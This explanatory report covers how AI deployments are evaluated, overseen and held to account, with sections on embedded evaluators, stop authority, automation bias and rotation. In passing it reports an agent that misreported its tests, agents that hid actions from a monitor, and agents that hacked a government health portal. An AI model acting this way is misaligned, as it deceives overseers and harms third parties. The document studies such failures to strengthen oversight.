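Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models' internals, has a different role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience". Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but a customer should not count help with building a system as an independent check on it.

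### The September pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short of that promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quoted wording comes from OpenAI.

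Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects mainly to the limits on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to speak with employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

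OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a set process to obtain statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

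The reply is a fair argument for starting with a small pilot, but it does not explain why the pilot falls short of the promise. Anthropic had agreed on much broader terms with METR a month earlier, when there were no standards either. OpenAI does have more assessors on site, though, and they are looking at different parts of its work. Mowshowitz thinks the terms do not meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the programme and considers its partners credible.

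The first complaint from inside the programme came within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be able to draw conclusions about that part, but not about whether OpenAI's models in general subvert their controls. The full results will take longer, as Transluce's six weeks run into January and Apollo's pilot lasts four months.

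### Whether six people can audit a laboratory

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks that six evaluators cannot adequately audit Anthropic. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell objects that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up. He has seen two auditors make real findings in the parts of a large organisation they had time to reach, while nobody examined the rest.

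This matters more for some claims than for others. Six people working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks have 4,080 hours, enough to read 40,800 transcripts of a model's work at six minutes each. A laboratory might produce a million transcripts in that time. If exactly one contained an attempt to disable a monitor, a random selection of 40,800 would have about a 4% chance of including it. Six people therefore cannot confirm by reading that a model never attempted subversion, which is the third of Apollo's four claims.

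A claim about a rate is much easier to check. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no problem, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Reading them would take 300 hours. A laboratory with 100 million transcripts would need a sample of almost the same size, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of transcripts.

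An argument can be even easier to test, because an auditor needs to find only one weak step. METR could tell that Anthropic's survey was poor evidence without reading a million transcripts. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, two researchers took three weeks to find a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions.

So a small team can show that a claim is false or badly supported, but if it finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that there is none. AI tools can help the team check more, although Chen and colleagues warn that these tools make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. That seems right, but the six should also publish what they did not examine, so that readers do not assume they approved it.

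### What laws and the White House Accord ask for

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, and the company being examined can narrow its scope. Legislators have started to address this. Illinois SB 315 would require the largest AI developers to have independent auditors examine their safety practices. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits and would give people a way to report misconduct.

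In the White House Accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. Unlike Altman's pledge, the Accord does not promise anyone the same access as an employee. NPR notes that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they negotiate with companies much more powerful than they are. OpenAI presents its November programme as part of its commitments under the Accord.

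The payments company can get some of this by requiring the vendor, in the contract, to supply any independent audit of the underlying model, including the version examined, the access the auditors had and any limits they reported. If the auditors examined last year's model, or could only send it questions, the security analyst will know that the report is weak evidence about the agent she has now.

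## Who owns the decision and who answers for it

The payments company's log shows that the agent misreported its tests on the refund code, the release engineer didn't check them, and nobody had given the agent the list of currencies. But the company can't learn from the log who should answer to the customers in Japan, or who may switch the agent off while engineers look for similar faults. The company would agree on both much more easily before an accident, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to name somebody else.

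### Four roles

A company needs someone to decide whether to use an AI agent and what it may do, someone to run it day to day, someone who can stop it, and someone to answer for any harm. Companies often name an "owner" without saying which of these roles the owner fills.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question and judge them and impose consequences. Software can produce an explanation, but consequences don't matter to it. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that a person has to be responsible for the process an AI is part of, because nobody can hire or fire the AI.

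The payments company could assign the roles like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on use | The executive who set the limit of five bad approvals in 1,000 | Grants, widens or refuses permissions |
| Operating | A senior engineer | Maintains the agent's instructions and inputs, tests each new version, collects reports of faults |
| Stopping | The security engineer on duty | Suspends the agent at once, without asking anyone |
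| Answering for harm | The same executive | Explains failures to the board and the regulator, and makes sure the company repairs the damage |

The executive has two roles because someone who decides without answering for the result will accept too much risk. If such a person counts only a share f of the loss L from a bad approval, the highest failure probability she will accept rises from b/(b + L) to

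b / (b + f × L).

Here b is the gain from a correct approval. With the security analyst's figures, counting only a tenth of the loss raises the threshold from about 0.5% to almost 5%.

If nobody decides on use, agents can spread through a company without anyone weighing their benefits against their risks. The software firm Workato commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives at large American companies. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that six in ten agreed that IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use, and that business units or individual employees had installed a third of them without IT's supervision. Workato sells tools for controlling agents, so it benefits from alarming figures.

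A missing operator is harder to notice. The agent at the payments company lacked the list of currencies because nobody was responsible for asking what information it needed. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that in a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

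### Stop authority

Stop authority is a named person's power to suspend a system without first getting consent from those who benefit from it. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions made the bot send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. That is at least 50 messages a minute, so an hour spent looking for a manager willing to switch the bot off would have added about 3,000 more.

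The best-documented case in which nobody had clear authority to shut down a system involved ordinary trading software. The American broker Knight Capital installed new code on all but one of its servers. On 1 August 2012, old code on the remaining server began sending unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no adequate procedures telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

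The person with stop authority should expect to be wrong most of the time. Suppose that switching off the payments company's customer service bot for an hour creates ten hours of extra work for staff, while leaving it on for that hour would do the equivalent of 500 hours of harm if it is leaking account details. Switching it off is worthwhile when

probability of a leak × 500 > 10,

which means whenever the probability is above 2%. Right at that threshold, 49 stops in 50 would turn out to be unnecessary. If managers criticise the security engineer for each of them, she will learn to wait for proof.

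The executive should not be the only person who can stop the agent, because she has promised the savings and stopping it would cast doubt on her own decision. The security engineer should not decide alone when to restart the agent, and restarting it needs separate rules.

The power to stop the agent also has to work in practice. The engineer needs the right credentials at three in the morning, and she needs to know what happens to work the agent has already started. A company can test this by having her stop the agent on an ordinary working day and timing how long all activity takes to stop.

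### Whom managers hold responsible

Business leaders disagree about who answers for an AI system's mistakes. In an autumn 2026 Wharton School survey that included more than 1,000 of them, about a quarter held the employee using the agent responsible for a consequential error. Roughly as many chose the employee's manager, and a similar share chose the risk team. About one in ten blamed the vendor, and about as many did not know, according to Entrepreneur. If these shares are right, two respondents picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five.

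The figures come from Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), the fourth in a yearly series by Wharton Human-AI Research and the market research firm GBK Collective. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) gives the full sample as 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior executives who was responsible, they most often answered that they had never thought about it.

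Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because who is responsible depends on what went wrong. At the retailer, the employee wrote the faulty instructions, but somebody else may have allowed a bot to email thousands of customers without a trial run. Respondents would blame the user if they imagined a careless instruction, and the manager if they imagined an excessive permission. Still, if the employee and the risk team each think the other answers for the agent, both will check less than they should.

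Most companies in the survey still have a person review the agent's work before it takes effect. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% of managers require approval before the AI acts, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with some monitoring. Most of these companies therefore have an approver who can be blamed for an error, whether or not she could have prevented it.

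People's expectations of who will take the blame are different again. Three in four of the IT executives in Workato's survey expected their own department's leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. That was more than twice the share who expected the vendor to be blamed. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Many of these executives would be answering for agents they had not approved. Further down the hierarchy, 43% of the 8,800 employees IBM surveyed said the blame fell on them when something went wrong with AI.

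### Putting an AI agent on the organisation chart

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on such charts. The study then tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how carefully managers check its work.

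In the experiment, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. They all saw the same material. Some were told they had drafted it with an AI tool, others that it came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, and others that it came from a human employee called Alex.

The researchers scored each review with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the reviewer flags):

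F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, a manager who flags 16 passages in documents with 20 errors, and is right about eight, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.44.

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

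| Managers with AI agents on their charts | Told it was an AI tool | Change when told it was an AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for finding errors | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or about 16% |
| Asked for another review, when asking could cost them money | 50% | Up 22 percentage points |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

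The researchers call this an "accountability wedge" because managers shift responsibility to a system that nobody can discipline. The human employee label did not produce the same pattern. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) mentions a participant whose colleagues casually blamed an AI system called "Kevin" for errors.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. If 23% of those in the experiment had AI agents on their charts, the main findings rest on about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The study did not randomly assign companies to put agents on their charts, and those that did were more often large or in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, and found that none did. These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary.

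Some news reports differ from the draft or make its findings sound broader. Human Resources Director's *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (2026) cites the *Harvard Business Review* version as finding that the label cut error detection by 18%, but doesn't mention that the draft found an effect in only one group. Fortune reports that participants assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about losing their roles, but the draft found no effect of the label on job security worries.

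Asana recommends the opposite. According to Startups Magazine, Asana argues in its report that companies will see value from agents only if they treat them as teammates, by giving them context, defining their responsibilities and measuring their accuracy. The payments company can do all of that without giving the agent a job title. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) reports Wiles's advice that a person should own every agent and be held responsible for what it does wrong.

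In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* surveyed a panel on whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management methods. Of the panel, 69% thought it did, while 25% thought existing methods could be adapted and warned that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people accountable. The organisation-chart experiment gives the minority some support, since managers shifted responsibility when their companies presented AI as a new kind of colleague.

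### Three lines

Banks and many other companies already divide responsibility for risk using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line provides a product or service and manages its risks. The second line, usually a risk or compliance team, advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of both and reports to the board.

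At the payments company, the executive and the engineers are the first line, the security and risk teams are the second, and the internal auditors are the third. The first line remains responsible for managing the risk even after the second has reviewed it. Under this model, the risk team's job is to question the decision rather than own it, yet a quarter of the Wharton respondents held the risk team responsible for an AI error.

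Jonas Schuett applies the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He argues that it could help them find gaps in their coverage of risk and give their boards information from sources besides management, but he does not test this. In 2013, however, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had promoted a false sense of security, because banks had blurred responsibilities and risk staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The same could happen with an embedded AI system if engineers assume that security will catch a problem and security analysts assume that audit will.

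Banks have applied these ideas to statistical models for years. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of models, meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get changes made. The regulators said this depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Banks also had to manage the risks of models they bought from vendors. In April 2026 American regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank may still apply the principles to an AI agent, but the new guidance doesn't cover how to do so.

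British rules put more weight on naming a person. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles have required banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital to make a specific senior manager responsible for managing model risk overall. The equivalent person at the payments company is the executive. If the company had given responsibility to an AI committee instead, each member could later say that the others had agreed.

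### The nearest human

The release engineer is the easiest person to blame for the faulty refunds. Her name is next to the approval, and the log shows that she took 50 seconds to give it.

When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame even if she had little control over the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs blame that could otherwise damage the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the crew to deal with a situation they did not understand.

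A later case shows why the idea needs care. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had failed to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job that required her to watch it for hours while almost nothing happened.

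Human sign-off is a safeguard only if reviewers catch a reasonable share of the system's errors, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. Managers in the organisation-chart study averaged an F1 of only 0.48 when they believed they were checking an AI tool's output, although reviewing such documents was part of their job.

Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 46% and 20%. Experience reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence, but did not eliminate it.

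Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If one change in 50 at the payments company is faulty and the agent catches 85% of the faults, about three in every 1,000 changes it marks as clean will still be faulty. At the company's current pace, an engineer who approved every change would encounter one of these roughly every six or seven months, and so would get very little practice at finding the agent's mistakes.

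*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. It concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for, and that the policies can therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

People and AI can still work well together when someone carefully divides the work between them. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists using this arrangement found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. The trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI, but it compared the whole arrangement with the existing one,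 which few companies do before adding an approval button.

At the payments company, the log makes it possible to divide responsibility fairly. The release engineer could have opened the test results and did not, so she should answer for that. She could not have known that the agent lacked the list of currencies. That was a job for an operator, but the company had not appointed one. If her manager expected 40 approvals a day, the executive should answer for a process that left her no time to review. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware states the principle in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake."

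### Oversight duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will legally require some of this for high-risk systems once the postponed duties take effect. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

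Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. If a serious incident occurs, deployers must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

The word "authority" matters most here. A junior recruiter who can in theory overrule an AI's ranking of candidates, but has to justify doing so to a manager every time, has little authority. According to IBM, 41% of heads of human resources believe that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI. Article 14's reference to automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because the radiologists' results suggest that knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. Neither article requires the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

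### How laboratories assign the decision

A laboratory alone is accountable for its decision to release its own model or let its staff use it internally, so the leading laboratories have written down who makes that decision.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to follow the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that let the committee require safeguards, including halting a model's release.

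Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They informed the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities instead go to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council.

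In each arrangement, the final decision belongs to people whose company gains from a release. An advisory group can make it embarrassing for a chief executive to ignore a warning, but can't prevent it. A board committee can overrule the chief executive, but only if it learns of the problem in time and is willing to use its power. Boards are also too slow to stop an agent while it is misbehaving. OpenAI's tests restarted in July 2026, a day after it had replaced the software its agents were using to exchange messages. The authority to call a stop would have been most useful if held by someone close enough to the tests to see the warning signs.

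The signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026 also agreed to have a board committee deal with these matters, in addition to internal controls and an outside auditor. Because the Accord is voluntary, only the company's own directors and shareholders, or a public that knows what the committee decided, can hold a committee to it. A committee would be easier to hold to account if it published when it had overruled management.

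### Answering after the harm

For a company that deploys an AI system, the legal position is often simpler than its internal disagreements. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, but the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In 2024 it rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

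Gaetano's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* cites a paper by the assurance company Warden AI that reaches the same conclusion about employers who use a third party's tool. Contracts can shift some of the cost. In IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025), Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 says that vendors may ask customers for indemnification, a promise to cover the vendor's losses, and that companies should negotiate such terms. The payments company should find out before the next fault whether its contract makes it pay for the vendor's mistakes as well as its own.

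Answering for harm also includes telling people about it. ITPro mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, one of the incidents that AI companies admitted after the attack on Hugging Face. The website was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in giving notice of the breach. Until the owner of a system knows about a break-in, it can't close the gap, check its records or warn the people whose information may be at risk.

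People who know about an incident are tempted to delay reporting it because they usually also have to explain it. In Workato's survey, more than a third of executives said their organisation would try to resolve a serious incident without disclosing it. A company may also have a better reason to wait, since its first account is often incomplete, but it can send a short notice of what it knows and correct it later. European data protection law gives the organisation in charge of personal data 72 hours to report most breaches to the regulator. But the developer of the agent that broke in may be the only one that knows about the breach. The payments company should therefore name the person who sends the notice and set a deadline that doesn't depend on the executive's approval.

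In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has ruled on these allegations, and ITPro quotes no reply from OpenAI to the suit. In the week of the suit, OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators and said that public reports from independent assessments could help people see how laboratories manage risk. It did not answer the allegations in that announcement.

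The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many tests OpenAI ran. The allegation about culture could matter more, because it is aimed at the people who set the company's priorities rather than at whoever ran a particular test. To prove or rebut it, both sides will need evidence of who approved each test, who knew about the warning signs, and who could have stopped the agents but let them continue.

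## Rotation of authority

Rotation of authority means changing, on a schedule, who approves, supervises or audits a system. After two years, the executive who decides what the payments company's agent may do will have a record to defend. If the agent starts missing more faults, she can admit that she trusted it for too long, or wait and hope that the next quarter looks better. With rotation, someone who did not make the earlier decisions has to review the same figures.

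### What can rotate

| Who changes | Problem | How it might arise at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| The supervising team | Personal investment in earlier decisions | The engineer who wrote the agent's instructions is slow to see that they caused a fault. |
| The approver | Collusion and falling vigilance | Two engineers wave each other's changes through, or one stops reading by her fortieth approval of the day. |
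| The auditor | Familiarity | After five years of lunches with the engineers, the auditor no longer asks to see the test results. |
| The person assigned to argue against the system | Predictability | Everyone can recite her objections, so nobody listens to them. |

A company should not rotate out a critic who believes her own objections, because a genuine dissenter helps a group more than someone playing devil's advocate.

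How often to rotate people depends on the problem rotation is meant to solve. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by asking people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. People doing this kind of monitoring therefore need to be relieved within the day, whereas auditors can rotate less often because they may take years to become too friendly with the people they audit.

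### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties divides a task between roles so that nobody can complete it alone. At the payments company, the developer who writes a change cannot approve it, and the engineer who maintains the agent's instructions should not be able to edit its log. Two-person approval requires two people to agree to the same act, as when a large bank transfer needs two signatures. Rotation differs from both controls because it requires a role to pass to different people over time.

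A company can have one of these controls without the others. A developer and an approver who have worked together for five years have separate duties, but they may be colluding. If approvers rotate but can approve their own code, each can misuse that power during their turn.

A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same source. In the audit at the payments company, engineers missed eight of the 20 faults (40%) that the agent had marked as clean. Two engineers judging independently would both miss 16%. But if the second has read the agent's comment and seen the first engineer's approval, she might miss 80% of what the first missed, and both would then miss 32% of the faults.

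### Loan officers who expect a successor

The evidence on rotation comes from banks, bribery experiments, accountancy firms and a hospital. None of these studies tested rotation among people who supervise AI systems, so applying their results to the payments company requires judgement.

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied the internal reports of a commercial bank that routinely moved its loan officers from one borrower to another. Officers held back bad news that reflected poorly on their ability. When they expected to rotate, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about whether borrowers would repay. Reporting bad news themselves did less harm to their careers than having a successor expose it.

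As with the auditors in Gujarat, an officer's honesty depends on the chance of being caught. If exposure would hurt her three times as much as admitting the problem, she should speak up whenever the chance of exposure is above a third. A successor with no reason to protect her raises that chance. This encourages honesty before the handover only if the officer knows that a handover is coming and the successor will be able to find the problem. A loan's failure eventually becomes obvious, but a fault that the agent missed may stay hidden unless the successor has the logs.

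### Strangers and partners in a bribery game

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999; journal version 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants, mostly students, played firms and officials for 30 rounds. In each round a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times that amount if she accepted. She then chose between a decision that gave each of them 36 talers and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other participants. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

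After taking a bribe, an official earned six talers more by deciding honestly than by helping the firm, so the firm had to trust her to return the favour. In fixed pairs she could look forward to the next bribe, but she could not count on another when the pairs were redrawn at random every round.

| | Same pairs throughout | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
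| Harmful decisions | 43.3% of rounds | 14.3% of rounds |

Rotation cut bribes by 44% and harmful decisions by two thirds compared with fixed pairs, though the figures for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same rules. Players were anonymous and changed partners far more often than any office could manage, and the experiment did not include the cost of training new officials.

Later experiments had partly similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

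Staff at the payments company are unlikely to bribe an approver with money, but they can use favours in the same way. If one engineer always approves changes for the product manager's team, she can let a late change through on a Friday and expect his support when she next asks for more staff. Picking the approver at random for each change weakens this arrangement, because neither can count on the other next week.

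### New auditors, old accounts

American audit firms have rotated the partners who lead their audits since the 1970s. After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut a partner's maximum term with one client from seven years to five. The partner must then wait five years before working on that client's audit again.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, during which there were 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner served, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. One exception was that clients announced more corrections to their past accounts in the two years after a rotation.

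Every partner in the study had to leave within five years, so it cannot show how a tenth year with the same partner would compare. The result is therefore not evidence that rotation does nothing. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, or that investors, regulators and the threat of lawsuits already keep American auditors careful.

Changing the whole audit firm is more disruptive. In the first year after a switch, auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls, and the audit regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit. Gipper and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the client explains both, although the old firm may have stopped noticing some of the reported weaknesses. Companies also rarely switch firms at random, and those that switch may already be in trouble.

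In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) studied the issues that auditors in 29 European countries named as most significant in each year's audit. These issues changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only a little when a new partner from the same firm did. The change shows that new auditors focused on different issues, though they may not have found more mistakes.

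Governments disagree about whether to make companies change audit firms. The European Union generally requires it after ten years for listed companies, banks and insurers, while South Korea introduced a similar rule in 2006 and dropped it in 2010. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) examined 128 studies of compulsory rotation of partners or firms. Favourable and unfavourable results were about equally common until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. Results depended on what each study measured, which kind of rotation it examined, its method and the country's other rules.

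If AI evaluators resemble auditors, a laboratory would get a fresher look by replacing METR with Apollo than by replacing one METR employee with another. But each new organisation would first have to learn the laboratory's systems.

### Bank examiners

State and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks in the United States on a fixed schedule. Because a bank cannot choose which supervisor comes next, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) could compare the two on the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures.

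Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that individual examiners also differ, with some persistently tougher than others. They found that banks with an unexpectedly lenient rating later had more bad loans, an increase of 0.1 percentage points compared with an average of 1.3%. A bank that keeps the same lenient examiner for years may therefore develop problems without any warning.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotate the staff who oversee large banks every five years, according to Starling Insights. It also reports that a 2024 government study found no such rule for the equivalent case managers at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The study warned that long assignments could lead to close relationships with a bank's management and interfere with the outcome of supervision.

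Agarwal and colleagues warn that inconsistent oversight can delay corrections. When tough and lenient supervisors alternate, a bank in difficulty might put off a painful correction until the lenient one returns. At the payments company, the product manager could likewise hold back a doubtful change until a lenient approver's week. Assigning changes to approvers at random prevents this and also helps the company measure how strict each approver is, but that measurement requires many changes. If two approvers handle 150 changes each, and one sends back 18 while the other sends back nine, the difference could still be chance.

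### Leadership that moves with need

Authority can also change hands without a schedule. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied emergency teams at an American trauma centre whose members changed constantly. Three people could lead a patient's treatment: the attending surgeon, who was the most senior; a fellow, who was taking an extra year after the usual training; and a resident, who was still in training. Staff expected only one of them to lead actively at a time. A senior doctor could hand over the lead and take it back, but a junior doctor could not overrule a senior one.

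In one case, the attending surgeon sat about eight feet from the bed, making notes while the fellow led. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon got up, questioned the fellow and ordered tests. He then went back to his chair, and the fellow was leading again within minutes.

Klein and colleagues interviewed 33 staff and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of roughly 175 patients. They argue that the leadership system keeps care reliable while training novices. But they studied one centre and looked for what its teams had in common, so their work cannot show whether patients did better than they would have under a single leader. It suggests that responsibility can stay clear when authority moves, if everyone knows who is leading and who can step in. An experienced supervisor of an AI system could similarly hand over to a newcomer while staying close enough to take back control.

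### What rotation costs

A new supervisor has to learn the job. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rose in the first year after a change of partner. According to Florio, opponents of compulsory rotation also argue that auditors have less reason to learn about a client they will soon have to leave.

A newcomer may trust an AI agent too much because she has never seen it fail. At the payments company, about three in every 1,000 changes that the agent marks as clean are faulty. An engineer who approved every change for two years would have a 97% chance of encountering at least one. If six engineers shared the work, each would handle about 50 changes in six months and have a 14% chance of encountering one. With short terms, most approvers would leave without having had a chance to catch the agent in a mistake.

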